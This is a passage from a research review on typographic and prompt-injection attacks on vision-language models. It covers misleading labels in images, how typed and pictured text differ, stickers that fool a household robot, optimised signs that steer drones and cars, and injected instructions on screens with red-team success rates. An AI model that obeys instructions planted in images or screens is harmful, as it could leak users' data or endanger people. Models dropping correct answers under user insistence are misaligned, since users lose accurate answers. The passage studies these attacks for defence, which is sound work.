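Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection*, asked models whether an image was a photograph or the output of an AI system. They added text or a logo that suggested the wrong verdict and counted how many correct verdicts changed. Three models could answer either directly or after reasoning, and reasoning made them easier to mislead in 42 of 48 comparisons. One of the four attacks was an instruction, such as an order to answer "real". Excluding that attack, reasoning made the models easier to mislead in 31 of 36 comparisons.

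Qwen3.8 showed one of the largest increases. On one of the two datasets, adding the label "fake" changed 42.4% of its correct verdicts on real photographs when it answered directly and 87.1% when it reasoned. Reasoning also made it less accurate on unaltered photographs and more likely to change its verdict when random words were added, though these changed far fewer verdicts (24.6%) than the label did. In the examples Lee and colleagues show, the model's written reasoning cites the added text as evidence for its verdict, which may help explain the errors.

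This seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues' finding that a written description protects a model. But their prompt told the model to write about the visual details, whereas a model that reasons freely can base its argument on the label. The tasks also differ in difficulty. A clock is easy to recognise, while the models in Lee and colleagues' experiment often missed AI-generated images even without added text. A label can more easily change a model's answer when the visual evidence is that weak.

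In reasoning mode, false labels misled the two larger versions of Qwen3.5 more often than the smallest one. A false label changed 56.7% of correct verdicts on real photographs in the 4-billion-parameter version, 90.4% in the 9-billion version and 88.8% in the 27-billion version. The tests used 100 real images, but the increase from the 4-billion to the 9-billion version is too large to be chance.

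Some misleading labels change models' answers more than others. A file path containing the word "fake" changed 79.5% of GPT-5.4's correct verdicts on real photographs and 97.4% of Claude Sonnet 5's. A path containing "real" changed only 17.4% and 13.8% of their correct verdicts on AI-generated images. The models may give "fake" more weight because people have more reason to pass off a generated image as real than to label a real photograph as fake, or their training data may simply have contained more files labelled as fake.

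### How models weigh words against the scene

A model could follow the text because the text is strong evidence or because the model gives text too much weight. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) found a way to separate these explanations in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*. They paired each of 2,765 questions with an image that supported one answer and a typed passage, rather than words in the picture, that supported another. They blurred the image or replaced words in the passage to make either source less reliable.

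They measured preference as log-odds, the logarithm of the text answer's probability divided by the image answer's. Let π be the log-odds with the question alone. Adding only the passage changes them by e_T, and adding only the image changes them by e_V. With both present, the predicted log-odds are

s = β_T · e_T + β_V · e_V + π

where β_T and β_V are fixed weights for each model and dataset. A positive s favours the text.

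Suppose e_T = 4, e_V = −2 and π = 0, with weights of 0.6 for text and 1 for vision. Then s = 2.4 − 2 = 0.4, and the model gives the text answer a probability of 60%. It favors the text answer even though it gives vision more weight, because the text evidence is stronger. If blurring the image halves the visual evidence to −1, s rises to 1.4 and the probability rises to 80%.

Barua and colleagues fitted the two weights on cases where at most one source was degraded, then predicted cases where both were. The formula accounted for 80–86% of the variation in preference in three of four small open models and 69% in the fourth, Gemma 3. A rule that follows whichever source is more confident accounted for only 45–61%. The models therefore seem to add up evidence from both sources. The same weights also predicted preferences when the researchers covered parts of the image and weakened the passage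 in a different way.

With clear inputs, the passage supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the image because it stated the answer. But Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V weighted text only 56–68% as heavily as vision. A model can therefore regularly follow text even when it gives more weight to vision.

The results on words in images fit the same formula in some ways, though these words may not follow it because they reach the language model through the encoder along with the object. Larger and more opaque words misled LLaVA more often, as expected if legibility adds to the evidence for the word. A gradual shift in evidence can also change the answer suddenly once the evidence for the word outweighs the evidence from the scene, which would explain why some location guesses jumped across an ocean while others barely moved.

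The formula also implies that a model can score well on SCAM for different reasons. It may read the note poorly, recognise the object very clearly or give written words little weight. The CommonPool models trained on few samples probably read the note poorly, but the SCAM scores don't show which explanation applies to GPT-4o. The weights may also depend on how the question is worded. Barua and colleagues varied the evidence but not the wording, and in the Stroop test, changing the wording alone moved Qwen2-VL's accuracy from 24% to 97%.

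## The same words as typed text and as pixels

Barua and colleagues' formula describes how a model weighs an image against a typed passage. It would also apply to the clock and the note only if words in an image affect the model the same way typed words do. Researchers have tested this by giving models the same text in both forms and comparing the answers.

### One question in two forms

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, gave seven generative VLMs questions from seven benchmarks. For five benchmarks, they rendered the questions themselves in black on a white canvas of 1280 × 720 pixels. For the other two, they used pages from scientific papers and screenshots of Wikipedia. They compared five ways of presenting a question:

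- all the text typed
- all the text in the image, including the instruction
- the question in the image, with a typed instruction
- the same, but with an instruction to transcribe the image and then solve the problem in one response
- two separate steps, in which the model transcribes the image and then receives its own transcription as a typed question

The two-step version tests reading separately from reasoning. If a model can solve a problem from its own transcription but not directly from the image, it read the image well enough, and its failure has another cause.

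The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. "Image" means that all the text was in the image.

| Model | GSM8K, typed | GSM8K, image | GSM8K, own transcription | MMLU, typed | MMLU, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8% | 96.5% | 68.2% | 92.3% | 90.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3% | 95.3% | 94.5% | 64.0% | 62.3% |
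| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1% | 94.9% | 96.1% | 78.3% | 73.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6% | 30.7% | 94.8% | 78.4% | 71.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0% | 42.5% | 87.9% | 59.8% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.5% | 24.8% | 20.2% | 67.8% | 67.4% |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.8% | 8.1% | 55.1% | 37.9% | 42.8% |

Sun and colleagues measured a gap of 1 to 8 points on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and of more than 60 points for several models on GSM8K. But with all the text in the image, only Qwen3-VL-8B lost that much on GSM8K, and InternVL3-8B was the only other model with a large loss. Qwen2.5-VL-32B lost almost nothing in this condition, but its accuracy fell to 4.5% when the question was in the image and the instruction was typed.

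The way a prompt presents a problem can matter just as much when everything is typed. Pixtral received both the original problems and its own transcriptions as typed text, but solved 3.8% of the originals and 55.1% of the transcriptions. Its low score on the originals must reflect the prompt more than its arithmetic ability.

Results on real documents were mixed. All five models tested on scientific papers answered more questions correctly from page images than from typed text, and GPT-5.2 improved from 51.9% to 77.3%. Sun and colleagues suggest that models have seen many such pages in training. On Wikipedia screenshots, however, five of six models did worse than with typed text, and GPT-5.2 fell from 97.5% to 71.7%.

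The gap varies between experiments, even for one model and one source of questions. *VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 30 models on typed and rendered versions of 1,500 questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 1.6 points overall, Qwen3.5-122B lost 4.1, GPT-5.2 lost 11.7 and the 241-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 lost 13.7. On the text-only questions, which come from MMLU, GPT-5.2 lost 13 points, compared with 1.4 in Sun and colleagues' MMLU test.

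### Unable to read, or not working it out

Qwen3-VL-8B solved 94.8% of the GSM8K problems from its own transcriptions, so it could read the text in the images. Sun and colleagues attribute its failure on the images to a lack of reasoning. Its responses averaged 618 characters when the questions were typed but only 32 when they were in images, too short to work through several steps of arithmetic.

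They also sorted 4,195 wrong answers by type, using GPT-5.2 to propose categories and people to review them. Calculation errors made up 11.1% of the errors on typed questions and 16.7% of those on images. The shares of factual and reasoning errors hardly changed, and the researchers conclude that images leave a model's knowledge and logic intact. This doesn't follow from shares alone, because if a model makes twice as many errors on images and the same proportion are factual, it makes twice as many factual errors.

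Their attempt to fix the problem gives better evidence for their explanation. They took a model's own correct solutions to typed problems and fine-tuned the model to write them when given images of the same problems. Training on GSM8K raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the images from 30.7% to 92.7% and slightly raised its accuracy on typed problems. InternVL3-8B, also trained on GSM8K, improved from 33.9% to 68.0% on images of MMLU questions, which it had not trained on.

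This training changed only the language model, so the vision encoder's output must already have contained the text. But training only the encoder raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy to 85.3%, so a successful fix doesn't show which part of the model caused the problem.

Too little reasoning about images can't easily explain the whole gap. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, Van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) told 15 models to reason step by step in every condition, and compared answers only on questions that a model had transcribed perfectly. On MMLU, GPT-4o mini still scored 84.4% with typed questions and 77.0% with images, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 90.1% and 85.1%. These two models may still have reasoned less about images. Other models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-14B, did equally well with both formats.

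Liu and colleagues instead blame limited perceptual robustness, meaning models read less reliably when text is small or in an unusual font. In their tests, accuracy was lowest with 9-point type and highest at 32 to 48 points, but even then it was lower than with typed questions. Sun and colleagues found that changing the font could shift accuracy by up to 47 percentage points, and that imitation handwriting lowered it the most.

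Van Sprang and colleagues found almost no effect of font, unlike Sun and colleagues. The results may differ because van Sprang and colleagues excluded questions the model had misread. If so, fonts matter mainly because some are hard to read, and models differ in how well they use the words once they have read them. Sun and colleagues instead attribute the disagreement to the measures used, saying that they measured accuracy while the earlier paper measured whether answers agreed. That explanation is less likely because van Sprang and colleagues also compared accuracy across fonts.

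### Pictures of words and pictures of things

When a whole question is put into an image, the model has to process more tokens, use its vision encoder, read the words, and recognise that the image contains a task. *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) separated some of these demands by keeping the question as typed text and replacing only a few words, such as "gas tank", with generated pictures of what they describe. It used 1,516 questions from MMLU, with an average of 4.6 pictures per question.

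They kept only questions that depended on the replaced words. Gemini 2.0 Flash had to answer the typed question correctly, fail when those words were missing, and succeed again when captions of the pictures took their place.

All 42 models tested did worse with the pictures, losing 19.6 points on average. The losses ranged from 4.2 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 47.4 for InternVL2-8B. In a group of nine models, the loss was 13.5 points for questions with one picture and around 20 for questions with more.

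Hua and colleagues ran two controls on those nine models. In the first, they restored the typed words and added blank white images the same size as the pictures. Accuracy stayed within one point of its original level, so the extra image tokens were not the cause. In the second, they replaced each word with an image of the word itself. The table compares those results with accuracy on typed questions and on questions with pictures of things.

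| Model | Typed words | Images of the words | Pictures of the things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.4% | 97.6% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0% | 97.6% | 90.3% |
| InternVL3-78B | 94.3% | 87.3% | 68.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.5% | 91.7% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5% | 90.6% | 76.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, reasoning version | 88.9% | 87.6% | 78.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 71.0% | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 70.7% | 69.0% | 52.3% |
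| InternVL3-1B | 50.2% | 29.7% | 28.4% |

Images of words and pictures of things both pass through the vision encoder, but seven of the nine models lost only 0.4 to 7.0 points with images of words. Most of these models' loss with pictures of things therefore comes from identifying the intended concept, not from reading or from the route through the encoder. The other two models, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and InternVL3-1B, lost nearly as much with images of words as with pictures of things.

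Pictures are difficult partly because they are ambiguous. A picture of a gas tank also shows a metal cylinder, whereas the words "gas tank" specify which description is meant. Two people choosing the intended concept from four options were right 92.0% and 89.2% of the time. If a reader misidentified one picture in ten, independently, about 38% of questions with 4.6 pictures would contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.9^4.6). The reader could often correct it using the rest of the question, but some of the 19.6 points probably reflects missing information more than a weakness in the models.

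For typographic attacks, the small loss when some words are images matters more than the loss when all the text is in an image. The models needed the words in the images to answer, and most used them nearly as well as typed ones. Qwen3-VL-4B lost 1.7 points in that setting, while the 8-billion-parameter version lost 7.4 points on MMLU and 62.9 on GSM8K when Sun and colleagues put all the text in an image. Perhaps models reason as usual when the question is typed, even if some of its words are images. Testing one model on the same questions with a few words, then whole sentences, then all the text in an image would show whether this is right.

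Models trained to reason lost an average of 10.1 points with pictures of things, compared with 25.5 for other models. Telling a model to reason step by step didn't reliably reduce the loss. It increased the loss by about 3 points for Qwen3-VL-4B and reduced it by about as much for the 8-billion-parameter version, so the reasoning models' advantage probably comes from their training.

### Evidence that contradicts what a model knows

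A model can understand a sentence equally well as typed text and as an image, yet be more likely to accept it in one form. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) tested this on 13 models. To establish a model's belief, they asked it each question five times without evidence and kept the question only if all five answers agreed. They then gave the model a passage supporting a different answer, either as typed text or as an image of that text.

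Their measure counts how often a model adopts the passage's answer in all three of its responses. If F_I is that rate for images and F_T the rate for typed text, the image-over-text gap is

G = 100 × (F_I − F_T) / (F_I + F_T).

A model that adopts the answer from 50% of images and 20% of typed passages has a gap of 100 × (50 − 20)/(50 + 20) = 42.9. Rates of 5% and 2% give the same gap, so a large gap can come from a small number of cases.

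On ConflictQA, a set of contradictory passages written by language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 42.9 and GPT-5.4 a gap of 15.3, meaning that both followed the image more often than the typed text. Eight of the ten open models were within about 5 points of zero. The two LLaVA models followed the typed text more often, with gaps of −5.3 and −9.2. Which source a model follows more often can also depend on the passages. GPT-4o had a gap of 9.8 on ConflictQA but −14.7 on NQ-Swap, which replaces the answer in genuine passages with a false one.

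Other research has found that VLMs tend to rely on text more than on images, but the images were usually photographs. Here, the typed text and the image contain the same words. The results give no general reason to expect a model to give less weight to a written statement because it appears in an image.

When models received a typed passage and an image of a different passage, each supporting a different wrong answer, the order often determined which one they followed. On ConflictQA, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a gap of −69 when the typed passage came last and 74 when the image came last. Eight of the 13 models changed their preference with the order, and seven of those favoured whichever came last.

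Image preparation also matters. When Lee and colleagues made Qwen2.5-VL process images as LLaVA does, in views of 336 × 336 pixels, its gap on NQ-Swap went from 9.7 to −37.2, close to LLaVA's −34.9. The smaller views may have made the passage harder to read, so the apparent preference for typed text may partly reflect a failure to read the image. Colouring the words that contained the answer also shifted models' preferences much more than colouring the entire passage.

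These differences extend beyond factual questions, since models also complied more often with harmful requests when Lee and colleagues put them in images.

### A user's false claim against a clear image

Typed text can also mislead a model about an image it otherwise interprets correctly. In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) selected 920 questions about photographs that all 11 models they tested answered correctly. They then typed messages telling each model that a particular wrong answer was right. After one such message, average accuracy fell from 100% to 51.7%.

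Gemini 2.5 Pro generated four kinds of misleading message. One simply insisted on the wrong answer, one argued for it using supposed details in the picture, one claimed expertise, and one used emotional language. For a photograph of a flying bird, the argument from details was that the lack of motion blur showed the bird was sitting. The table gives the accuracy of six of the models after one message.

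| Model | Insistence | Argument | Claimed expertise | Emotional language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.3% | 90.7% | 93.8% | 91.6% |
| GPT-4o | 26.4% | 79.6% | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| InternVL3-8B | 75.6% | 45.4% | 58.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.8% | 42.6% | 59.1% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.3% | 10.5% | 16.6% | 23.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.9% | 14.0% | 16.7% | 17.5% |

Insistence without any evidence about the picture changed nearly three quarters of GPT-4o's answers, compared with only a fifth for the reasoned argument. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training to follow instructions makes some models accept repeated claims.

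Typed text seems to mislead GPT-4o far more than handwriting does, judging by its 26.4% and its result on SCAM, where it chose the object in 96.8% of photographs with a misleading handwritten note. But the tests also use different photographs and questions, and the text itself differs. The note is a single word that makes no claim about the object, while in the typed message, the user directly states that the correct answer is wrong.

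A fair comparison would put the same sentence, such as "the answer is sitting", in the user's message in one condition and on a sign in the photograph in another. A third condition, with the user's message rendered as an image, would separate the effect of pixels from the effect of who appears to be speaking. If both versions of the message changed models' answers but the sign did not, the apparent speaker would explain the difference.

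### What reading leaves out

Typed text gives a language model the words but not their appearance. An image gives it both, which could help it, for example, tell a scribbled note from an official sign. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reading ≠ Seeing*, asked 15 models about the appearance of printed text in 250 images covering 26 fonts and four writing systems. Each question had four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

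Thirteen models identified the text's colour in at least 89% of the images. Accuracy ranged from 25.2% to 80.8% on font family and from 22.0% to 52.4% on size. The best model scored only 33.6% on style (regular, bold, italic or bold italic). In the detailed error analysis, models answered "regular" for 67–80% of the images and almost never chose bold italic.

Fine-tuning on 3,000 examples raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on size from 44.4% to 66.4%, but its accuracy on style stayed at 27.6%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the encoder can't make the comparisons that style requires, such as judging whether strokes are thicker than normal for the font. But the encoder might represent thickness in a form that this brief training did not teach the language model to use. A linear probe trained on the encoder's output to distinguish bold from regular text would help settle this.

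Zhou and colleagues also used a separate test in which the words sometimes named a font. When the words named one font and appeared in another, the Qwen models scored 6.7%, the same as guessing among the 15 options. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the meaning of the words completely overrides the look of the letters, which resembles the Stroop results, where CLIP usually picked the written colour instead of the ink. But the score alone doesn't show that the models answered with the written name.

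Models can also miss words in an image. In İncidelen and colleagues' images of overlaid letters, they missed shaded text that people could read. When the prompt explained that there were two texts, the two Gemini models usually returned two, but the second was mostly unrelated to the shaded words. Sometimes models got a few letters right and filled in the rest with plausible ones. The encoder had therefore picked up some of the shading, but the output didn't show which letters came from the image and which the models had filled in.

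The models could read the shaded text in shrunken images, which suggests that sharp outlines keep them from reading it at full size. But İncidelen and colleagues did not test the shaded text alone at full size, so models may just have trouble reading large, soft letters. They also used only one style of overlaid lettering, and ordinary overlapping text, such as a stamp on a document, may be easier to separate.

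### How fully pictured text becomes language

The language model processes typed and pictured versions of a task with largely different components at first, but the processing becomes more alike near the answer. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared the two versions of five tasks in Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma 3 12B. One task was arithmetic, with a sum such as "56 + 14" either typed or written in an image. The other four used pictures of scenes, objects or people in one version and typed descriptions or names in the other.

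For each task, in both typed and pictured form, the researchers estimated how much each attention head and MLP neuron affected the answer. They then found the smallest set of components that preserved at least 80% of the model's preference for the correct answer. After correcting for chance, the sets for the typed and pictured versions shared 18% of their components on average. Overlap was almost zero where the model processed the typed data or the image, 12% at the question tokens, and 38% at the last token, where the model forms its answer.

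Different components can still perform the same function. When the researchers swapped the components used at the question's tokens or at the last token between the two versions, the model performed about as well as before. Swapping the components that processed the typed data or the image lowered its performance much more.

Image tokens resembled the matching typed text only in later layers, which may be too late for the remaining layers to use them fully. Nikankin and colleagues therefore copied the image tokens' vectors from a later layer into an earlier one and ran the model from there. This closed about a third of the gap between typed and pictured versions on average. Only one of the five tasks used pictured text, so these averages mostly describe pictures of things, and pictured words may resemble typed ones in earlier layers.

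Van Sprang and colleagues measured how often the vectors for an image matched those for the correct typed word better than those for any other word. Images of written words matched the correct word more often than photographs of the things they name. Models with better matches also gave more consistent answers when the same question was typed or shown as an image, although this correlation comes from a small number of open models.

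In strong models, a legible word in an image is nearly as usable as a typed one. This fits with the shared copying heads, which may handle both forms late in processing. But the two forms can still affect a model's behavior differently. Some models stop working through a problem when all of it is in an image, and how readily a model accepts a passage as true can change with the form and order of the evidence.

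Models also make little use of some visual details that a person would use to judge a piece of writing. A strong model looking at the clock can probably use the word "taxi" much like typed text, but may have less access to the cues that show it was scribbled on a note. Experiments in which typed text conflicts with the picture can therefore suggest how such a model combines evidence, but researchers need to put the note in the picture to measure how much weight the model gives it.

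## Written instructions in a scene or on a screen

In a picture of a clock, a note that reads "taxi" and a note that tells the model to answer "taxi" can lead to the same wrong answer, but they work differently. The first is false evidence about what the picture shows, and it works if the model reads it and gives it more weight than the clock. The second is a command. It can work even if the model identifies the clock with complete confidence, but only if the model also treats the words as if the user had written them.

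A prompt injection is an attack that hides an instruction in material a model processes during a task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 defines the attack as successful if the model follows the instruction "as if it had come from the user".

A written command can therefore fail at three points. The model may not read it, may recognise it as part of the picture and not the user's request, or may accept it as an instruction but decline to carry it out. Suppose a model reads 90% of signs, treats half of those as instructions and carries out 40% of these. It then obeys 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 18% of all signs, but so would a model that reads only 18% of signs and obeys every one it reads. A low rate alone therefore doesn't show that a model can tell text in the picture from the user's request.

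### Whose words they are

A model has to follow some of the instructions that appear in pictures. People photograph homework questions and expect an answer, and in one of Sun and colleagues' conditions, the instruction to solve the problem was also in the image. A self-driving car has to obey a stop sign but not a placard held up by a passer-by. The model therefore has to work out where an instruction came from and whether its writer has any authority over the task.

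Models receive enough information to tell pictured words from typed ones, at least at first. The two kinds of text occupy different token positions, and Nikankin and colleagues found that almost entirely different components process them early on. The distinction may be weaker near the answer, where more components overlap and, in some models, the same attention heads copy both typed and pictured words. These experiments used arithmetic, object questions and transcription, and none included a command the user had not given.

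No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether a model represents the source of an instruction and whether that representation affects its response. Researchers could show a model a photograph of a sign with a harmless instruction on it, then the same photograph with the sign blank and the instruction typed by the user. A linear probe, trained on some instructions and photographs and tested on others, could test whether the model's later layers distinguish the two cases. Patching the information about the source from one run into the other would show whether it affects whether the model follows the instruction.

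*The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* (2025) claims that robots controlled by VLMs accept instructions written in their surroundings, such as on a wall, as legitimate commands. Even if this is true, the VLM may still represent where the words came from without using that information.

### A household robot that trusts a label

False labels can cause physical errors even when they contain no command. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) tested this on a simulated household robot that had to find an object the user named, pick it up and take it somewhere. They placed a sticker with the object's name closer to the robot's starting point than the object was. The robot still followed the user's request, but it could mistake the sticker for the object.

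The robot's standard object detector, DETIC, isn't susceptible to written labels, so the researchers added CLIP. DETIC outlined the objects in view, and CLIP compared a cropped image of each one with the user's request. If the best match scored above 0.28, CLIP's label replaced DETIC's. Without stickers, the requested object scored 0.28 to 0.30 and other objects 0.17 to 0.25. The experiment therefore shows how an error in CLIP can spread through a robot that relies on it, but provides little evidence about the original robot.

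Even without stickers, the robot completed only 10 of the benchmark's 1,199 tasks. In another 49, it failed only when putting the object down. Iranmanesh and Liu tested the stickers on these 59 tasks so they could attribute new errors to the attack. With the stickers, the robot picked up the wrong object in 40 of them, or 67.8%. Because the sample is small, the margin of error for similar tasks in other simulated homes is about 12 percentage points either way.

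CLIP made two kinds of error. In 37 cases, it matched the sticker to the user's request, and the robot picked up the sticker. In the other three, the sticker was partly hidden behind a knife, so the cropped image of the knife also contained the sticker. CLIP scores the whole crop, so it labelled the knife as the requested object.

The rest of the robot's software then acted on CLIP's mistake, storing the label in a three-dimensional map of the room with no record that it came from written text. The robot sometimes explored for several seconds before returning to the sticker, and it never checked the object again before picking it up. In seven cases it delivered the wrong object. In another 33 it carried the wrong object to the destination but failed to put it down, a problem it had also had with the right object before the attack.

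In the remaining 19 tasks, the sticker never scored high enough to replace DETIC's label. Iranmanesh and Liu attribute this to the viewing angle, obstructions and the way DETIC cropped the image. They had placed the stickers to be easy to see and to appear before the real object, although they describe the viewing conditions as uncontrolled. A sticker placed at random would probably mislead the robot less often.

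Raising the threshold would not solve the problem, because the real object never scored above 0.30. Iranmanesh and Liu say that a sticker scores in the same range as the object it names. The sticker might score even higher, since Lin and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.317 between a picture of a word and the same word typed, though they used different images.

### Signs that steer cars and drones

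*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested signs on VLMs that make decisions for vehicles. The paper later appeared at IEEE's 2026 conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. In one task, a drone had to make an emergency landing on either an empty roof or a crowded one. In another, a drone had to find a missing police car. In the third, a car had stopped at a crossing with pedestrians on it.

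An automated search chose the wording and appearance of the signs. The table shows how often each model made the attacker's preferred choice on images that the search had not used.

| Attacker's preferred choice | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5-8B, no sign | InternVL2.5-8B, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land on the crowded roof | 0.0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Follow the wrong car | 0.0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
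| Drive on towards pedestrians | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

Burbano and colleagues emphasise that the attack succeeded at least half the time in every task. But InternVL chose to drive on in a third of cases even without a sign, so the sign raised that rate by only 18 percentage points.

GPT-4o was misled more often than InternVL, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to GPT-4o's better text recognition. Yet the handwritten notes in SCAM rarely misled GPT-4o. A model's ability to read text well makes an attack possible, but the attack's success also depends on the task and the sign. Nobody had optimised the SCAM notes against a model, and naming an object in plain view is easier than choosing a landing site.

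The three tasks also mix commands with false labels. The driving signs are commands. The sign on the wrong car is more like a false label, because the drone is still trying to find the police car. The landing sign could be either a command to land on the crowded roof or a false label that makes that roof seem the right choice. High success rates across all three tasks therefore don't show how often a model mistakes a stranger's command for the user's.

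Some plain commands failed. The driving system correctly stayed stopped when a sign told it to go on, and in one example the same word failed in one set of colours but worked in another. If the model ignored the first sign because a stranger wrote it, it should have ignored the second too, unless the new colours made the sign look more official. The new colours may also have made the word easier to read. Asking the model to transcribe both signs would help separate these explanations.

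The signs worked in physical tests as well as in simulations and on stored images. When the researchers printed them on paper and placed them in view of a small robotic vehicle's camera, the attack succeeded at least 87% of the time.

### Instructions on a computer screen

A model that operates a computer usually sees the screen through screenshots, so an instruction in an email or on a web page can reach it as an image. The user may only have asked for a summary of the email. If the model can also open files and send messages, following the instruction could expose private data.

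Anthropic measures this risk with Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan that adjusts its attacks based on how models respond. It makes 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. The table shows results for models that reasoned before acting, without the additional safeguards that check for injected instructions. The Opus 4.8 figures come from the July card, and the others come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September.

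| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.50% | 6 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 4 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.18% | 1 of 14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |

Only two of the 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. One of those came through Opus 4.8, an older model that answers in Fable 5.1's place when a safety filter blocks a request. These rates may overstate the risk from a typical attacker, who can't practise on the exact task. But one email can reach thousands of agents, so even a low rate could produce some successes. Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026.

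Earlier models were far more vulnerable. VentureBeat reported that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, succeeded 17.8% of the time on screen-control tasks. Within 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others. The two 200-attempt rates correspond to 11 and 8 of 14 scenarios, which suggests the test had 14 scenarios, like the later ones.

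Reasoning made the newer models harder to attack. Without it, attacks succeeded 3.57% of the time against Opus 5 and 4.86% against Sonnet 5. The July card listed a rate of 0.39% for Opus 5 without reasoning, but Gray Swan later found that reasoning had been on in those runs. Opus 4.8 was slightly easier to attack with reasoning (7.14%) than without it (6.21%).

In Lee, Kim and Lee's tests, by contrast, reasoning usually made models more likely to rely on a false label. The kind of text may explain the difference. A model that reasons about an unexpected command can detect that the user never asked for it, but it may treat a label as more evidence. The models and their training also differ, so this explanation is tentative.

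Gray Swan compares companies' models on a fixed set of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios covering coding, tool use and screen control. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases. The best model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%. On an earlier version of the benchmark, the rates were 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 20.8% for its GPT-5.5 and 2.0% for Opus 5. Opus 5's rate was 4.8% on the newer version, so rates from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

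The comparison has other limits. Gray Swan tested the Claude models with Anthropic's general safety filters but without its protections against prompt injection, and tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have different safeguards. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 gave no separate rates for different kinds of task, and Google's card for Gemini 3 gave no absolute rates. The Decoder reports that OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

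These rates don't show whether instructions in images are more dangerous than typed ones. On Gray Swan's fixed attacks, Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable when controlling a screen, where attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use. With Shade, coding was more vulnerable than screen control, with 9.26% of attempts succeeding compared with 0.07%. But Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses in Shade's coding test, and no attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

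Anthropic's browser test also mixes both forms, because the model can see a page as a screenshot or receive its text directly. Attacks succeeded in 2.64% of attempts against Fable 5.1 without safeguards. A controlled test would present the same page and hidden instruction to the same model, once as a screenshot and once as text.

### Harmful requests shown as pictures

A user can also put a harmful request in a picture. The source of the request is then clear, but the model should refuse it. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) found that such requests succeeded more often when the picture's embedding was closer to that of the typed text (correlations of −0.71 to −0.93 between distance and success in four models). They also found that GPT-4o and Claude complied less often when the request was in a picture than when it was typed.

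Poor reading would explain the correlation, since a model can't comply with a request it can't read. But the distances came from separate embedding models, so they don't directly measure what the four tested models read. Legibility also doesn't seem to explain the whole difference between pictures and typed text, because GPT-4o and Claude still complied less often with requests in pictures than with typed ones when the pictured text was easy to read.

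Another possibility is that safety training on typed requests doesn't fully transfer to images. Models would then comply more often with requests in images, as Lee, Yoon and Kim found. But GPT-4o and Claude complied less often with requests in images, so incomplete transfer can't be the main influence on those two models in this experiment. They may have learned to be more cautious about text in images, or they may be less likely to treat it as a request.

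Both explanations could hold in the same model. Weaker safety training for images would raise compliance and poorer reading would lower it, so the two effects could cancel out and leave similar rates for typed and pictured requests. Researchers could separate them by comparing refusals only on requests that the model had transcribed correctly, as van Sprang and colleagues did for ordinary questions. If the model still complied more often with pictured requests, incomplete transfer of safety training would be the more likely explanation.

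## Making models ignore misleading text, and what that costs

A VLM that can't read can't be misled by a note that says "taxi", but it is useless to anyone who needs a street sign or an invoice read. Until recently, researchers mostly tested defences with questions about objects, so a method could score well just by making the model unable to read. In the models released with *Dyslexify*, removing the text-reading heads made CLIP much harder to mislead but also much worse at reading. Hufe and colleagues recommend these models only where the risk from misleading text outweighs the value of reading.

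### One scene, two questions

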